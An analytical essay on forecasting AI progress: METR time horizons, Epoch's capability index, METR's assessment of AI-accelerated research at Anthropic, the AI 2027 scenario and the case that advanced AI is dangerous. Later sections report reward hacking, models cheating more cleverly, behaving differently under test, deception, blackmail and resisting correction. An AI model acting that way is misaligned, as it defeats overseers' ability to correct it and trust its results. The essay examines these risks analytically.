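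An ordinary benchmark, meaning a fixed test for AI models, is useful only for a short time, because it can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% or near 100%. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer show whether the next model is better at mathematics.

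Epoch's answer is to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the statistical framework. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

and a computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same test can share a scale if other models and tests link them. Todd counts 37 benchmarks in the index.

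Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150 and, in September 2026, gave GPT-6 Astra 167. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that November that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's points are hard to interpret on their own, but people have noticed that about five correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra over thirteen months would then be 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. That fits METR's own trend quite well, although both measures rely heavily on coding and mathematics.

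The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that scales of AI capability, unlike thermometers, don't have equal steps, so nobody can say whether one gain was larger than another. This is a good objection to claims that progress has sped up by some percentage. It is a weaker objection to a forecast that models will complete month-long tasks by some date, because "a month-long task" is meaningful without a capability scale.

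### From a one-hour task to a month's work

METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons doubled every seven months, but its January 2026 update found a faster pace. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that update, reports a doubling about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months (89 days in METR's own figures) for those released in 2025 alone.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, and the title describes the situation fairly. According to a report by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

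Suppose the target is a working month of 167 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Since 2^7.4 is about 167, the horizon has to double about 7.4 times. The table shows when it would reach the target at three speeds. It then repeats the calculation from Astra's release in September 2026, taking a working week as 40 hours, and adds a working year of 2,000 hours.

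| Doubling time | A month's work, from 1 hour in February 2025 | A month's work, from 40 hours in September 2026 | A year's work, from 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | June 2029 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Four months | August 2027 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 89 days | December 2026 | March 2027 | January 2028 |

In the first column, the choice of doubling time moves the date by two and a half years. In early 2026, people could honestly have used METR's data to make AGI look either imminent or distant. Later readings have narrowed the choice. By September 2026, the seven-month trend would have given a horizon of about 6 hours and the 89-day trend about 76 hours, so the reading of 40 hours implies a doubling time of roughly three and a half months. This is only approximate because METR changed its tasks in between.

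The forecast also depends on the target task length. Moving it from a month to a year brings back most of the uncertainty, and neither length is a definition of AGI. Todd thinks that if the trends he reviewed merely continue, they would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could get there in one to two. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. That exception is weaker now, because the doubling time was seven months then and has since shortened.

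### Reliability and the shortage of long tasks

Gary Marcus thinks a 50% success rate is a low standard. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* replied to people who thought Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart by reaching a time horizon of 16 hours. He argued that the model reached 16 hours only at 50% success, and that reliability is the main problem with these systems. At 80% success, its horizon was about 4 hours. A company can accept a 50% success rate if it can easily check the result and try again, as programmers often can, but that rate is a poor standard for moving a ship.

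METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher levels. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. If METR is right, demanding more reliability delays the date at which models reach a given horizon by a fixed amount. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 horizons of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, a gap of 3.8 doublings, or about fifteen months at four months each. But the two horizons grow at the same rate only while β, the slope of the curve relating success rate to task length, stays the same. If the curve becomes shallower as models improve, the 80% horizon falls further and further behind the 50% horizon.

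There are also too few long tasks to measure the best models well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the new collection as nearly saturated. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

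An interval that wide covers more than a year of progress at recent speeds, so one model's result is weak evidence on its own. The trend is more reliable because it covers several years and many models. METR's November update also added much longer tasks, but METR estimated how long they would take people instead of timing anyone, because few people will spend months on a test problem.

METR's measurements of how long people take are weak even for shorter tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls its sample of people exceedingly small and biased towards its researchers' peers. METR says its times are probably too long because its contractors lack the background of someone who does the job. If every time is too long by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the trend line but doesn't change its slope. A tenfold error would delay any given horizon by 3.3 doublings, or about thirteen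 months if each doubling takes four months. An error that grows with task length would also change the slope, and METR has few timings of long tasks to check for one.

### How to count cheating

Because a program scores the work, a model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs by hand, by keyword and with language models, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the score. Their decisions matter most for long tasks, where six attempts at each of 31 tasks make only 186 runs. If a model cheated in a tenth of those runs and METR counted them as successes, the model would look noticeably stronger.

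Counting faked results as failures makes sense, since an employer would not pay for them. But it may underrate a model that cheated on a problem it could have solved honestly. Applying the same rule to every model is fair only if the models cheat about equally often. If a new model cheats more than earlier ones, it may appear to be no improvement on them.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite end, unlike most jobs. Its paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, lists 16 factors that make a task messy, such as irreversible mistakes or success that is hard to measure. Models did worse on messier tasks. A summary in METR's *Notes* describes a related problem with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that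 passed the automatic tests.

METR replies that models improved on messy tasks at about the same rate as on tidy ones, so messiness would again only cause a delay. The writer Ramez Naam disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same day as METR's November update. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI agents doing their own researchers' work. At 80% success, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for faulty tools and tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The horizons he extrapolates from the benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than in the extrapolations, so the gap is widening.

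A widening gap is the most serious problem for the trend argument, because a fixed delay can't explain it. But the same company's data look different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were therefore better at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March, which means that the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

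Both findings can be true if β fell, and OpenAI's figures suggest that it did. A rough curve through its two points for each month gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, while the length of task that agents finished 35% of the time rose from about an hour and a half to nearly six hours. Two points are too few to fit a curve well, and researchers may have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved. Still, this is some evidence that agents are getting much better at occasionally finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. If that continues, forecasts based on 50% horizons will be much too early for any job that needs reliability.

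Performance also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves its models to users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports how models did on the tasks requiring judgement in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

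Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this. A model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well, so the method works best when a program can do the scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates the recent acceleration to the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which companies trained this way, and warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Defenders of the trend can reply that models are improving at those tasks too, but from a lower starting point. The November results come from one round of testing, so they don't settle this.

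### How long spending can grow

The remaining premise is that the inputs will keep growing. Computing power for AI has grown three- to fourfold a year. Its price had been falling by about 30% a year, according to Todd, so spending has to grow roughly two and a half times a year to sustain that pace. A company that spent $100 billion one year would need to spend about $1.5 trillion three years later. *METR Time Horizons* projects that this growth will slow after 2030, when continuing it would cost trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner accepted the same limit in 2024. He thought AGI would probably come during the rapid build-up or else take much longer.

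The philosopher Toby Ord expects the slowdown sooner. He argues that recent gains came mainly from inference scaling, or using more computing power each time a model answers. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, inference adds an expense with every answer, so the company cannot keep multiplying it for long. *METR Time Horizons* says that if Ord is right, progress will soon return to its pre-2024 pace.

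The essay makes a similar point about reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training, a company can give it ten times as much and raise the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. The increases that added little to the total happened in 2024 and 2025, and the essay predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027.

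These objections have decent replies. Todd estimates that Anthropic's coding agent can do a one-hour task for 30 cents, while a person would cost $30, so inference costs could grow a hundredfold before the person was cheaper. Revenue has also helped pay for the expansion. By his figures, the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

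The slowdown had not appeared in METR's measurements by November 2026. If it comes in 2027 and horizons go back to doubling every seven months, models would still reach the table's working-year horizon around the end of 2029. On Ord's argument, then, the date would move back by a year or two. The delay would be longer if spending stopped growing, because all progress would have to come from better methods, and researchers also need computing power to find and test those.

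## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

Many people who expect superintelligence soon think AI research will get faster because AI systems will do more and more of it, whereas extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue at about the same rate. Good made a version of this argument in 1965, but he thought a machine had to surpass people at everything before the speed-up began. In the modern version, it begins earlier. Researchers at AI companies spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and working out what went wrong, and models can already do a good deal of that. A model that was excellent at this work and mediocre at everything else could still speed up development of the next model, which would be even better at the work.

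Few people now doubt that AI helps researchers. But researchers also have to wait for computers, so people disagree about whether faster researchers make models improve much faster. They also disagree about whether the gains can keep the process going once the easy improvements run out.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known version of the argument is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A team member outlines it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and progress then accelerates. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. By about 2029 machines do most of the work in the economy, and if their goals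 differ from people's, they could move against humanity as early as 2030.

The whole scenario depends on the step in 2027, when agents take over the coding. A company can then try more ideas each month with the same staff. This produces better agents, which can take over other parts of the work, such as deciding which experiments to run, and each such change shortens the wait for the next. The scenario therefore allows two years for agents to become really useful and only about one more to get from there to superintelligence.

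Political rivalry keeps AI development from stopping. The US government takes notice of AI in early 2027, perhaps because it promises a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare, and begins to treat AI companies rather like defence contractors. China steals the leading American model and stays almost level with the US. Both countries then have a reason to automate research fully and cut corners on safety, which a company without rivals might not do.

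The team did not present these dates as its median forecast. Kokotajlo still thought 2027 the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion, but his median had slipped to 2028 by publication, and other members expected it later. The post's author suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about bottlenecks, Kokotajlo kept replying that his model already included them and would have given a faster result without them. That is a fair answer, but the conclusion then depends on how large he assumed the bottlenecks to be.

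### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

A simple model, of a kind economists use for research in general, shows what the argument needs. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is then

g = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

where c is a constant. λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace, and λ is lower if extra researchers mostly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, because each doubling of A divides the pace by 2^β.

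While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, effort grows with A. In the simplest case the two are proportional, and the equation becomes

g = c × A^(λ − β)

so everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. Suppose λ − β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each doubling multiplies the pace by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next one takes only 0.71 times as long. The lengths shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. If λ − β is −0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last.

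| λ − β | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 40 months |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 12, 17, 24 | 75 years |

Software can't become infinitely good in the forty-first month, so something outside the model has to stop the process before then. But ten doublings would make software about a thousand times better, and they could take three years or seventy-five, depending on the difference between two numbers that nobody has measured well.

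Past progress gives a clue to λ and β. In this model, when software improves steadily, its growth rate is λ/β times that of effort. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms gave about a threefold gain a year. If effort is measured by the number of people, which presumably grew more slowly, λ is well above β. If it is measured by computing power for experiments, which may well have grown about threefold a year too, λ and β are roughly equal, and the loop would be on the dividing line.

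Computing power matters because researchers have to test their ideas. Suppose effort is the geometric mean of labour and computing power, so that both count equally. If AI labour grows with A while computing power stays fixed, the exponent falls from λ − β to λ/2 − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the values that gave the 41 months, the new exponent is zero, so software keeps doubling every 12 months without speeding up. If thinking can't replace experiments at all beyond a certain point, progress would slow as ideas got harder to find, because even a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same computers.

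People who expect an explosion can reasonably reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that better algorithms let an experiment of a given size run on less computing power, which is much like having more computers. If that effect is strong, it restores most of the acceleration. It is weaker if researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the newest ones, since companies keep making those larger. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR, discussed a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

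### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders can't see most of the data that would test the model. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine a good deal of it. METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to extracts quoted by Mowshowitz, they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for the computing power used in each area of training, records of how much more efficient the company's algorithms had become, headcounts, staff surveys and counts of code written by staff. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests.

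METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

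The estimate depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, who believes in the acceleration, admits that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its previous pace. A single jump and a faster pace are hard to tell apart over one year. But one good idea could produce a jump, while the feedback argument requires the pace to stay high and then increase further.

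METR also says its figure could be too high. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later year look fast, and AECI is skewed toward tasks whose answers are easy to check. The figure could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated gains in the models' usefulness.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause it. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, this guess means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (80% of the extra 0.9). But Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the guess from the public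 version, and the remaining evidence is much weaker.

Some of the evidence comes from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. In an earlier survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR doubted that even the smaller figures were right.

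Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to calculate that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' total output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Others at METR disagree with him, and his calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when a machine can produce code for almost nothing.

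### The redactions and METR's independence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the removal and the fact that its findings depended on the missing material. It accepts that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR's updated rules would now require recusal in such a case. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong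 social ties to people at AI companies. Six METR employees also work in Anthropic's offices under a separate arrangement, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions there too. METR depends on the company's willingness to provide all of this access.

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the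 acceleration.

These disagreements are good evidence that METR does not simply repeat what Anthropic tells it. They give less reason to trust the 1.9 figure, because Anthropic is about to sell shares and has some reason to welcome news that its research is speeding up.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra infers from the doubled pace how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

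She begins with the two sources of progress, training compute and better algorithms. METR had ruled out an acceleration in training compute, so algorithmic progress had to speed up by more than a factor of two for total progress to double its pace. She puts that speed-up at two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments did not speed up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Anthropic has also been using up easy ideas faster than before, so it needs ever more labour just to hold the new pace. She roughly estimates today's gain in labour at ten times.

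Cotra asks readers to imagine that every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

If the next models speed researchers up further, progress gets faster still, and she calculates that an extrapolation she calls "naive" reaches superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, Todd gets a somewhat slower result by extending Anthropic's own measurements of automated research. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and the research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

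Cotra notes that her tenfold figure fits the twelvefold figure that Anthropic staff reported, but METR gave those reports almost no weight. Her figure also depends on her assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counts for 70% of research, a 3.7-fold gain in labour is enough for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. If it counts for 30%, the gain has to be 21-fold.

The scarcity of computing power that makes her figure so large also makes the next doubling harder. Suppose training compute and algorithms contributed equally to progress before AI began to help. To double the total pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour. To quadruple it, they must improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the labour, even if new ideas don't get harder to find. The second doubling therefore requires AI to multiply researchers' work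 by a further factor of more than five. That could happen quickly if the models keep improving as they have, but a doubled pace today doesn't make it likely on its own.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described even a fourfold speed-up of staff in everything they do as very unlikely, and said that believing in one would radically shorten its author's timelines. Cotra's arithmetic makes it difficult to accept both METR's doubling and METR's guess about its cause while still believing that the gain in labour is small.

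### How Anthropic responded

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, and promised an analysis by Anthropic within weeks.

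His second reason fits Anthropic's stated worries, since publishing a method for faster research would make the danger worse. But it also means the public will see less of the evidence for the feedback loop when that evidence is stronger.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it if its models improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who has read METR's report, thinks it already has.

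### OpenAI's data and the case for a smaller effect

OpenAI published data on its own research later in November. Mother Jones reported that, on a measure similar to METR's, the data showed only a small increase in the rate at which OpenAI's models were improving. Its reporter considered the data richer than the public version of METR's. This result counts against the feedback argument because OpenAI's models are about as strong and its staff use them heavily. If AI had doubled the pace at one company, some of the speedup should be visible at the other.

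Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. A company that starts behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, so its progress looks fast until it catches up. METR allows for something similar, saying that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But catching up can't explain progress after a company reaches the front, because it has nobody left to copy. Naam's explanation will therefore weaken if Anthropic keeps up its new pace from there.

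Another explanation, which Naam summarises, comes from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also hire more people, run more experiments and pay for more practice problems to train its models on. METR saw data on several of these inputs, but readers of the public version can't check how it weighed them.

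The two explanations also overlap. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Even at $20,000 a day, one researcher's AI would cost about $5 million over 250 working days, if the company paid that price. An economist could attribute the resulting progress to spending and METR could attribute it to AI, and both would be right. The forecast depends on whether the same money buys more research each year. If it does, the loop can continue on a fixed budget; otherwise it lasts only as long as spending grows.

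Epoch AI links an acceleration in AI progress to the reasoning models of 2024. This suggests that people can speed up progress by devising a new training method, without AI doing any of the research. METR may have partly had this in mind when it said that other causes mattered in late 2025.

Naam's figures for real research at OpenAI and Google also count against AI 2027. They show agents reaching 80% success only on tasks of a few minutes. By that standard, the task lengths in the original scenario are over 100 times too long. He concedes that the gap is only about seven doublings, which would take two years at the recent pace, but he finds much slower growth on real work.

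AI that can do only short tasks could still produce the speed-up that METR reports. METR's sources at Anthropic said that AI helps mainly as an assistant, and an assistant that often fails can still save time if somebody checks its work. But researchers could supervise only so many agents, so checking would become the bottleneck, and the model's assumption that effort grows in proportion to AI capability would fail. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against the explosion than against the doubling.

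### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

Mathematics provides clear evidence that AI can do research. Mother Jones describes the best models as already superhuman at it, and in November one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Even if that proof fails, models can clearly do more than answer exam questions.

A mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, so a model can attempt a thousand proofs overnight, discard the ones with errors and learn from the rest. Some AI research is similar, such as making a program run faster or lowering a small model's error rate. Finding out whether a training method will help a very large model is much less like this, because a test may take weeks on thousands of chips, and a method that worked on a small model may do nothing for a large one.

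Mathematics also lacks the feedback loop, because a new theorem seldom improves the system that proved it, whereas a new training method might. Rapid progress in mathematics therefore shows that AI can have valuable ideas, but it doesn't show how λ compares with β.

### Observations that would decide between the two views

If the feedback is strong, Anthropic should make clearly more than two years' progress at the old rate in the year to October 2027. Another two years' progress would mean that the gain was real but had stopped growing. A return towards one year's progress would suggest that Anthropic had been catching up or had made a single jump.

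Similar measurements at other companies would help too. OpenAI and Google already lead the field, so if their progress sped up as their researchers handed more work to AI, catching up would be a poor explanation. OpenAI's small increase might also become a large one over the next few updates, since this kind of feedback starts slowly. Naam's 80% horizons are worth watching for the same reason. If they begin to double every few months, researchers will spend less time checking AI's work, and a move from assistance to automation will look much closer.

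None of these would show how much of the gain came from AI. A company could find out more directly by giving randomly chosen research projects last year's models instead of the newest, then comparing how far they got with the same staff and computing power. Those projects would lose some progress, so a company in a race would probably hesitate. A less disruptive option would be to publish how much computing power it needs each year to reach a fixed score, along with its headcount and its spending on experiments. Outsiders could use these figures to test Imas and Garicano's explanation against METR's.

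People outside the companies can look for results. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate. The records of algorithms are the most relevant, because the feedback loop is supposed to produce better algorithms. But companies keep their best algorithms secret, so an explosion could be under way for some time before it showed up in public records.

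## The argument that the path to AGI is dangerous

AI that speeds up its own development could become far more capable than the people who started it. Many researchers think such a system would be extremely dangerous, and a few expect it to kill everyone. A rapid intelligence explosion would leave less time to prevent such an outcome, but the argument doesn't depend on one, because a superintelligence that took twenty years to arrive could also have the wrong goals.

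The argument has five premises. Companies will build AI much more capable than people. Nobody can yet reliably give such a system the goals its makers want, or check which goals it has. If its goals are wrong, it will resist correction. Its resistance could succeed, and people might not get a second attempt at giving it the right goals.

A person can find each premise fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because the argument needs all five to be true. Modest disagreements about the premises can also lead to large disagreements about the conclusion. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59%. At 70% each it is 17%, and at 50% it is 3%.

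### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that "much more capable than people" describes one definite thing. In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged him to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined and replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He accepted that AI has real dangers but thought "doomerism" might be counterproductive. He objected that people who expect doom treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals through dull and clever people to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

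Pinker believes in general intelligence as a way of comparing people, because those who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others. In a passage Hanania quotes in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, he calls this irrelevant to AI. He argues that cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems, but nobody learns how to build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating from that correlation.

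Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument depends only on that. He listed occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that models would improve much, and each time they did. He also cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores. He compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper claiming that machines can never be larger than people because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

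Alexander is right that models have improved at almost everything together. Pinker admits that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*. The 80% figure doesn't show that a single ability lies behind the scores, because training a model on more data with more computing power would raise most of them anyway. But a forecaster can expect the next model to be better without knowing why the scores rise together.

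An AI that is better than people at everything does not necessarily have power over them. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, criticizes podcast guests who point out that gorillas now depend on what people do, and who invite listeners to imagine being the gorilla, without saying which abilities would let an AI put people in that position. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay from January 2026, is more specific. It describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and nothing in the description requires a single scale of intelligence.

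Pinker answered Alexander again, at great length, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire with Rand as the judge, Robbins (2026) points out that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

### Setting a model's goals and checking them

Training adjusts a model until it scores well, without programmers writing down its goals. Amodei compares this to growing something rather than building it. He says AI systems have already shown obsessions, flattery, deception, blackmail and cheating, none of which their developers wanted.

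Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots practical. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) publishes three public lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores. If a model can get a high score by cheating, training strengthens the cheating. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but training still rewards the cheating they miss, and some models have learned to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

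Similarly, checking is difficult because a model can behave differently in a test than in use. Developers have weaker models watch stronger ones and read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Christiano says nobody has yet shown that these methods work, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

The opposing view is that alignment has gone rather well. In a 2023 debate, recorded in Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, the researcher Quintin Pope said he thought it was "basically solved". Chatbots usually did what people asked, and they still do. But Pope was speaking before companies trained agents to work alone for hours on automatically scored tasks, where much of the cheating now appears. Alex Turner, who recently resigned from Google DeepMind, also thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected, but he still gives a 25%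 chance of doom in Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

### Why a system might resist correction

Bostrom expected resistance because power helps with almost any goal, and a switched-off system can't achieve any. Amodei describes how training might produce the same result. A model trained on a huge variety of tasks may learn that gaining control helps with many of them, and then seek control in the real world too.

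Pinker thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. That would be a good objection to the claim that clever machines naturally crave power, but Bostrom argues that a machine could seek power simply as a means to its goals.

Amodei's own objection is more serious. He thinks the argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, while Anthropic's researchers find that models are psychologically much messier. Models pick up a range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. He concludes that first principles don't show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable. But he accepts a weaker premise, that models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and destructive, and that one of these is enough to make a very capable model dangerous. For example,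 a model might take some moral idea to a monstrous conclusion, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players.

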